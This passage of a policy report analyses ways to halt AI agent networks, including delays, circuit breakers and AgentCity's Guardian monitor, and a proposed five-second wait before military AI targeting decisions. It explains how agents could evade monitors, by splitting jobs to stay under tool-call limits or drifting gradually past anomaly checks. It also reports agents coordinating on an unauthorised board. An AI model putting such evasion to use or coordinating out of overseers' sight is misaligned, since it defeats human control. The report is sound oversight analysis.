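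*c* × *p* × *T*

other agents. With 20 instructions an hour, a 10% success rate and one hour to stop the agent, the result is two. Each of those agents infects two more, and the outbreak grows. If the result is below one, the outbreak dies out.

A rate limit reduces *c*. At eight instructions an hour, each faulty agent infects 0.8 others on average, and the whole outbreak averages only five agents, including the first. A hold works differently. Suppose the network holds every instruction for *h* hours and deletes any that are still waiting when someone stops the sender. The average is then

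*c* × *p* × (*T* − *h*),

so a 36-minute hold also reduces it from two to 0.8. But if nobody deletes the waiting instructions, the average stays at two. The hold then only makes each round of infections start 36 minutes later.

### Why no single operator can stop every agent

An owner can stop its own agents, and a marketplace can suspend the agents that trade there. But Reid and colleagues point out that no central party has the standing to enforce a shutdown on the open internet. Hugging Face likewise had no way to switch off OpenAI's agents in July.

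*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous technologies, examined about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, using two language models to classify each one. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents that remained after screening, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop would have been possible, incidents with agents mostly lacked the technical means to stop the system, while cases such as deepfakes and fraud mostly lacked someone with clear legal authority to do so. The 80% may be too high for AI systems in general, because people are less likely to report a problem that somebody stopped early.

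Existing law offers little guidance on how to stop networks of AI agents. Perez surveyed forty legal and policy documents on AI and found that only seven contained binding requirements for stopping a system. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop or when the system may restart.

### Three proposals

Reid and colleagues recommend a mandatory delay between an agent's decision and its action in a market. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes circuit breakers with several levels of severity. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) gives numerical triggers for an economy in which agents with different owners write their own working rules.

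| | Mandatory delay | Tiered circuit breakers | AgentCity |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Nothing, since it applies to every market action | Signs of trouble across the network, such as a rapid rise in transactions between agents | One agent's tool calls, messages and departures from its usual output |
| Who may stop whom | The marketplace delays every agent that trades there | The market's controls slow or pause some agents, or nearly all of them | A monitor freezes one agent, and repeated freezes stop the whole project |
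| How activity resumes | The delay runs out | The market reopens fully once the anomaly has been classified and, if necessary, contained | A human panel decides |
| Tests | No result given | Still to be done | Planned |

### A delay before every market action

The mandatory delay is meant to give sellers, regulators and other agents more time to respond, and to damp feedback loops like the one in the energy market. Reid and colleagues do not say how long it should last.

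Whether a delay damps the swings depends on its design. Suppose 10,000 agents decide at noon to switch to the cheapest seller. With a one-hour delay, all 10,000 orders arrive at one o'clock. The seller has an hour to prepare if the marketplace shows it the waiting orders, but it still receives just as many at once. A delay can even make the swings worse, because the agents act on hour-old prices. If the marketplace spread the orders over ten hours, the seller would receive 1,000 an hour and could raise its price gradually. Agents whose orders were still waiting could then cancel. A staggered delay with a right to cancel therefore looks more promising than the same wait for everyone.

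Reid and colleagues also suggest clearance periods, which give owners time to intervene after their agents agree a deal. In their example, a company authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000, then realises it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit during the negotiations. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. A clearance period would give the company a chance to cancel. It would also leave the seller uncertain about every sale until the period ended.

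### From rate limits to a system-wide pause

Tomašev and colleagues worry that a group of agents might have abilities that none of them has alone. They want agents to trade in a controlled environment where connections to the outside world are monitored and every agent has a registered identity and a known legal owner.

The circuit breakers would monitor the whole market for signs such as sudden volatility, a group of agents taking an unusual share of resources, or a jump in the rate at which agents create new tools. The mildest response would raise the cost of transactions or limit the request rate of particular fast-moving agents, and could also apply to one part of the market. The most severe would pause all non-essential agent activity. The paper gives no numerical thresholds and doesn't define "non-essential".

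Stopping an agent also means finding the work it has handed to others, so Tomašev and colleagues want the system to track delegated tasks. They also want it to have a safe way to resume if the interruption was unwarranted. Both are easier inside a controlled market than on the open internet, where an agent can hire help that the market's operator never sees.

### AgentCity's numerical triggers

AgentCity's monitor, called the Guardian, freezes an agent if any of the following happens during a task:

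- It makes more than 40 tool calls.
- It exchanges more than 120 messages.
- Its output differs from its recent work by more than two standard deviations.

For the last trigger, software converts each output into a list of 3,072 numbers that represent its meaning. It then measures how far the output is from the average of the agent's last 20 completed tasks. Two scoring programs from different suppliers must agree before this trigger causes a freeze.

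Comparing an agent with its own past has two weaknesses. The score does not apply until an agent has completed five tasks, so only the two counts apply to a new agent. An agent that changes gradually shifts its own average, so it may never differ from that average enough to cause a freeze.

A freeze stops the agent immediately and saves a record of its state. A panel of people then chooses one of four outcomes. If the alarm was false, the agent restarts the task without penalty. If the instructions were at fault, the panel can amend them and let the agent try again. The panel can also give the task to another agent or end the whole project. Only people can change the thresholds.

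Three freezes within 20 minutes (more than three in one passage of the paper) trigger an Emergency Stop, which halts the whole project. False alarms alone could cause this. If the scores follow a normal distribution, about 2.28% of ordinary outputs will score more than two standard deviations above the mean. With 100 checks in 20 minutes, the chance of at least three false alarms is about 40%. Requiring both scorers to agree would reduce that chance by an amount that depends on how often both flag the same ordinary output.

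Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that someone could also cause an Emergency Stop on purpose, with three suspicious-looking interactions spread over 19 minutes. They propose making this harder by requiring more freezes for agents with a good reputation, up to six for a perfect score, and by letting the panel remove false alarms from the count.

The proposal would also double the counting period after each Emergency Stop, from 20 minutes to 40 and then 80. This seems backwards, because if the number of freezes needed to trigger a stop remains the same, a longer period gives an attacker more time to cause them.

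### What simulations have tested

Ruan and Zhang plan an experiment with 200 agents over 200 rounds. Halfway through, they will add 15 hostile agents and remove 20 of the most reputable ones. They leave the Guardian's false positive and miss rates to a later paper.

Other simulations from 2026 support the concern about cascades more than they support delays. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* reports that trading agents based on language models inherit and amplify herding, the tendency to copy others. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* placed agents in simulated financial systems and tried three ways to stabilise them. All three helped, and one of them, coalitions led by the participants, cut the average failure rate in bank runs from 77% to 26%.

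That is a large improvement, but a coalition is a different remedy from a compulsory wait. In a bank run, depositors withdraw their money because they expect others to do the same. A coalition can give them a reason to stay, whereas a pause may only postpone the rush until the bank reopens. *Agent Bazaar* instead trains the agents to take account of the harm they do to the market. A useful next experiment would be to run the same simulated market with no delay, a uniform delay and a staggered delay.

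### Blockchain timelocks

AgentCity would run on a blockchain, a record that many computers maintain together so that none of them can alter it alone. Many existing blockchain programs that manage large sums of money use a timelock, which delays changes to the program itself. A change approved by vote waits in a public queue, often for about two days, before anyone can put it into effect. During that time, users who think the change is harmful can withdraw their money, and in some systems a designated guardian can cancel it.

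Beanstalk, a cryptocurrency project, lost about $180 million on 17 April 2022 despite a waiting period in its emergency procedure. The procedure let a two-thirds majority put a proposal into effect once 24 hours had passed since its submission. The attacker submitted a harmful proposal, waited a day, then borrowed enough money to control two-thirds of the votes for a few seconds and immediately approved and executed the proposal. The waiting period came before the decisive vote, so there was no delay between the proposal's approval and its execution. Anyone could have examined the proposal during that day, but there was little sign of urgency because the attacker did not yet have the votes to pass it.

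At Compound, a lending service, the delay held up the repair of a faulty update. The update, made at the end of September 2021, contained an error that paid some users far too many reward tokens. The company's founder, Robert Leshner, said that nobody could switch off the payments and that any change would take seven days to go through the voting process. Tokens worth tens of millions of dollars remained exposed while the correction waited.

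The two cases suggest that it should be faster to pause a system than to change it. Beanstalk's emergency procedure was dangerous because it could make any change, including one that gave away the project's money. Compound needed an emergency power that could only pause the payments. A marketplace for agents could let a duty officer suspend transactions immediately but make new permissions wait two days. The officer's power would need limits, since somebody could misuse it to shut down a competitor.

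### Agents that move elsewhere

Perez warns that a stop may come too late, halt only part of a system, meet resistance or be activated wrongly. A marketplace's delay covers only part of the system if agents can trade elsewhere. Tomašev and colleagues expect pressure to do so, because safety checks put agents at a disadvantage by making them slower and more expensive than careless ones.

It doesn't take many departures to undo the benefit. In the earlier example, a 36-minute hold cut the average number of new infections from two to 0.8. If a share *x* of the instructions travels by a route without the hold, the average becomes

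2*x* + 0.8 × (1 − *x*),

which exceeds one when *x* is more than a sixth. The fault can then spread again, even though five-sixths of the instructions still wait.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest safety certificates that let careful agents charge more. Customers might pay the higher price if they bear the losses when an agent fails, but they have less reason to if the losses fall on strangers. Perez proposes a legal duty to keep a working means of stopping an agent at every site where someone could halt it, and emergency powers for public authorities over the infrastructure that agents run on. An agent that leaves a marketplace still needs computing power, so these measures would be harder to avoid than marketplace rules, though only where governments cooperate.

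### Users stranded by a halt

Halting one agent can disrupt others that depend on it. Suppose an agent has paid for a hospital's supplies but has not yet booked the delivery when a system-wide pause begins. The supplies stay in the warehouse, and the hospital's own agent may be unable to order from anyone else. Perez compares this with a railway, where stopping one train affects the rest of the network.

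A stop may also affect far more people than intended. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages, ending on 1 July, after training a classifier to block the safeguard bypass that had prompted the order.

The tiers proposed by Tomašev and colleagues reduce this risk, because a rate limit on a few agents leaves the others working. For a full pause, the operator would need to decide in advance which services are essential and let agents finish or reverse transactions they have already begun. Each exemption could let a faulty agent continue, so the list has to be short.

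### Thresholds that agents can anticipate

An agent that knows the limit can stay just below it. If the limit is 40 tool calls per task, the agent can split a 100-call job into three tasks. Agents that expect a pause may also rush to act before it, as traders may before a market halt.

The July incident shows how much activity a limit on individual agents can allow. According to Perez, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on their unauthorised board. That is about 58 each, so the average agent would have stayed well below AgentCity's limit of 120. The agents that coordinated the others may have exceeded it, and the limit on tool calls might have caught more. But a measure of total traffic, such as those Tomašev and colleagues propose, would have had a better chance of revealing the cooperation.

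Tomašev and colleagues would also hide the monitoring details from the agents. AgentCity instead makes its rules public so that owners can check them. Secrecy makes evasion harder, but it also makes a stop harder to challenge. The US government disclosed no specific national-security finding to support its June order, according to Perez, and Anthropic argued that the power to block a model should be part of a transparent legal process. A marketplace could publish what it measures and how owners can appeal, keep the exact thresholds secret, and let an independent auditor check that it applied them fairly.

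## A proposed five-second minimum before lethal decisions

Armed forces use AI to recommend targets, and an officer can approve a recommendation almost as soon as it appears. In *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposes that Congress require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack.

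ARI imagines an intelligence officer on a destroyer. Her screen shows a fast boat approaching the fleet, a confidence score of 94% and a recommendation to attack. She has time to read the score, but not to check whether the radio signal the software linked to the boat came from it. She approves the attack, and the system logs her approval.

### What the rule covers

The minimum would apply by default to decisions to attack people or "platforms", such as ships, vehicles and aircraft, when the decision is not time-critical. It would not apply to systems that intercept incoming projectiles. Some armoured vehicles, for example, carry a system that destroys approaching rockets within milliseconds. A rocket fired from 100 metres away at 200 metres a second arrives in half a second, so a five-second delay would leave the vehicle unprotected.

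Commanders could waive the minimum for operational need. They could also require a longer wait, for instance where many civilians live near the target.

The proposal sets a minimum wait but does not specify what must happen before it ends. ARI objects to systems that attack with no human approval, yet a weapon that waited five seconds and then fired by itself would satisfy the minimum as ARI words it. The waits can also overlap, so if six recommendations reach one officer at once, she has less than a second for each and all six attacks still comply. A stricter rule would require an explicit decision on each target and limit how many targets one person reviews at a time.

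### No law has adopted it

No bill or US military rule appears to have adopted the five-second minimum. The main US rule, Defense Department Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase that has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explained that the earlier version neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a person to approve each attack. The department kept that approach when it reissued the directive in January 2023.

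The 2023 directive requires a weapon to complete its attack within a time frame that matches the commander's intentions, or else stop or request more instructions. This limits how long the weapon may keep going, but sets no minimum time for the operator to think. The directive also exempts some defences against time-critical attacks from its senior review process, a distinction similar to ARI's.

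The directive may already have changed. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *NATIONAL SECURITY PRESIDENTIAL MEMORANDUM/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update it. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. One point of dispute is how to define a weapon system. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software linking sensors to weapons should count as one in its own right. ARI's rule would need a similar definition, because it applies to software that only recommends an attack.

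The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would require that operators can supervise autonomous weapons, intervene and end an attack. It would also require records of how a system selected its targets. But the bill does not specify what human judgement would look like, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. *US senator introduces legislation to establish AI safeguards for Pentagon operations* (Güldoğan, 2026) reports that a separate bill from Senator Adam Schiff would make people in the chain of command responsible for any use of lethal technology.

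The House has passed its own defence bill, which includes a programme for reporting AI incidents (MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*). By 17 November, the Senate had not taken up its version, and committee staff were negotiating a compromise. Both bills expire if Congress does not enact a final version by 3 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

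International rules are further off. In November, the 128 countries in a UN weapons convention agreed to "elaborate" an accord on autonomous weapons by 2028, but did not commit to a binding treaty. Banner and Backbone's *Banner Brief*, a newsletter that summarises press coverage, reports that the US had proposed five more years of work towards a non-binding accord.

Even if Congress adopted a minimum, someone would have to check that weapons met it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials from three of those projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

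### Where the number comes from

ARI bases the five-second minimum mainly on studies of drivers taking back control from a self-driving car, because little research exists on weapons operators. It says that drivers need at least about three seconds to build even a minimal understanding of the situation, and that their understanding keeps improving until about seven. Five seconds is midway between the two. ARI claims only that five seconds makes judgement possible, not that it guarantees judgement.

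Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?*, ran a related experiment. They showed 34 people animated videos of a three-lane road, each lasting between one and 20 seconds. After each video, the viewers marked the other cars' positions and estimated their speeds. Accuracy about positions stopped improving with videos of around seven to 12 seconds, but estimates of relative speed were still improving at 20 seconds.

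Five seconds therefore seems short even for understanding a road, and the viewers knew what they were looking for and could see all of it. The officer on the destroyer may need to look up the source of a radio signal or ask another ship what it sees, and five seconds is barely enough time to ask.

ARI's upper limit has a different weakness. ARI supports the limit with research in which soldiers became worse at telling friend from enemy when position updates arrived about ten seconds late. That research shows the effect of old information, but a hold need not make the information older, because the screen can keep updating while the officer thinks. The recommendation still gets older during the hold, so the software should check the target again before it fires.

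### Automation bias

Extra time helps only if people use it to question the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without looking for evidence against it, or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave 80 students a simulated flying task. All the students had instruments they knew were always right, and half also had a computer aid that pointed out events and recommended actions. When the aid failed to mention an event, the students who had it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the instruments contradicted the aid's advice, students followed the advice about 65% of the time.

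The participants were students, so the exact rates may not apply to trained officers, but professional pilots made the same kinds of error in a related study. The experiment also shows that having the right information on the screen is not enough to prevent these errors.

More time does seem to reduce the bias. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi and colleagues (2022) asked people to predict students' school results with an AI model's help, giving them 10 to 25 seconds per case. When the model was wrong, people disagreed with it about half the time with 10 seconds and about two-thirds of the time with 25. This supports the idea of a delay, but the shortest time tested was twice ARI's minimum, and people still accepted about half of the wrong answers.

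The timing of the delay may also matter. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several ways to make 199 people think before relying on an AI's advice about food. One made them wait 30 seconds before seeing the advice. As a group, these designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation, although people liked the most effective designs least. ARI's five seconds start after the recommendation appears. A targeting system could instead show the officer the radar track and images but withhold the 94% score until she had formed her own view, though this would take longer.

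An officer who sees hundreds of correct recommendations may also develop approval fatigue, as users of coding agents do, and just wait for the five seconds to pass.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot, a US air-defence system, shot down two friendly aircraft. It hit a British Tornado on 23 March, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing the pilot.

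ARI uses the Tornado as its main example and says the operator had less than ten seconds between detecting the aircraft and hitting it. But according to the UK Ministry of Defence's 2004 accident summary, the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. A five-second minimum would have given them no extra time.

According to the British inquiry, the crew could make two checks, and both pointed to an enemy missile. They saw that the Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado, from its flight path, as a missile that homes in on radars. They also sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado did not answer, probably because its equipment had lost power.

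The crew could not easily check which friendly aircraft were nearby. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the US, so they relied on a radio relay through another Patriot unit. According to the inquiry, a fuller picture of the airspace would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. They had also been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

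One finding does support a delay. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting would have helped even if nobody had thought any harder, because new evidence was about to arrive. The summary gives no figure for how long the crew would have had to wait.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found in a 2005 report that the Patriot system operated largely automatically and that its operators were trained to trust the software. This suited a heavy missile attack, but the actual campaign involved about 41,000 allied flights and nine enemy missiles that threatened areas under Patriot protection. With so many friendly aircraft, even a tiny false positive rate could kill allied crews. The board recommended more operator involvement and control.

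The shootdowns also show a gap in ARI's exclusions. In both cases, the Patriot system misidentified an aircraft as a missile. If a rule exempts incoming projectiles from the delay and relies on the computer to identify them, an aircraft misidentified this way would get no delay, even though the delay was meant to catch such errors. Requiring separate confirmation that the target is a projectile would close the gap, but there may not be enough time for that check when the missile is real.

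### An opponent who fires first

The main military objection is that an opponent without the delay will fire first. Suppose two ships detect each other at the same moment. One fires automatically after a second, while the other has to wait five. If their weapons take three seconds to arrive, the first ship's shot lands after four seconds and may kill the second ship's crew before they can fire, even if they have already made the right decision.

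An opponent that knows the delay can also plan around it, for example by sending drones that stay hidden until they are four seconds from their target. A drone that explodes on impact is both an aircraft and a munition, so the exclusion for projectiles might not clearly cover it. If jamming cuts a weapon's link to its operator, nobody can review the decision during the five seconds.

ARI accepts much of this. It says that if China or Russia deploys systems that attack at machine speed, a five-second minimum will put the US at a disadvantage. It would therefore limit the minimum to decisions that are not time-critical, exclude defences against projectiles and let commanders waive it.

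This reply works well when the target is far away. A boat at 40 knots covers about 100 metres in five seconds. If it is five kilometres from the destroyer when the recommendation appears, it takes about four minutes to arrive, and the hold uses only 2% of that time. A planned attack on a building usually leaves even more time.

But in those cases the officer could also take a minute and check much more. In a close fight, even five seconds may be too long, so a commander would waive the rule. The five-second minimum therefore matters most for the fairly narrow range of decisions in which the officer can spare five seconds but not much longer. For other decisions, its main benefit is to stop officers from approving attacks by reflex. ARI expects commanders to set longer minimums where they can, but its proposal doesn't require this.

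The effect of the five-second minimum also depends on how often commanders waive it. They would probably need waivers most in intense fighting, when officers are busiest and most likely to trust the machine. ARI does not say how long a waiver could last or who would review it afterwards. If commanders had to record each waiver and the reason for it, investigators could at least find out whether waivers had become routine.

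### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's rules for civilian AI specify what overseers must be able to do, but not how much time they must have to do it. Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also remain aware of automation bias.

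Article 14 sets no minimum time for any of this. "Effectively" could imply enough time to think, but a regulator or court would have to decide how much that is. For one use, identifying people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, the article instead requires two qualified people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions for purposes such as policing and border control. A second reviewer may catch an error that the first would miss however long they looked, although both can share the same bias towards trusting the machine.

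The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, as Gardhouse and colleagues note. Even then, they will not cover the destroyer's targeting software, because the Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a police force later adopted the same software for civilian work, the exclusion would no longer apply.
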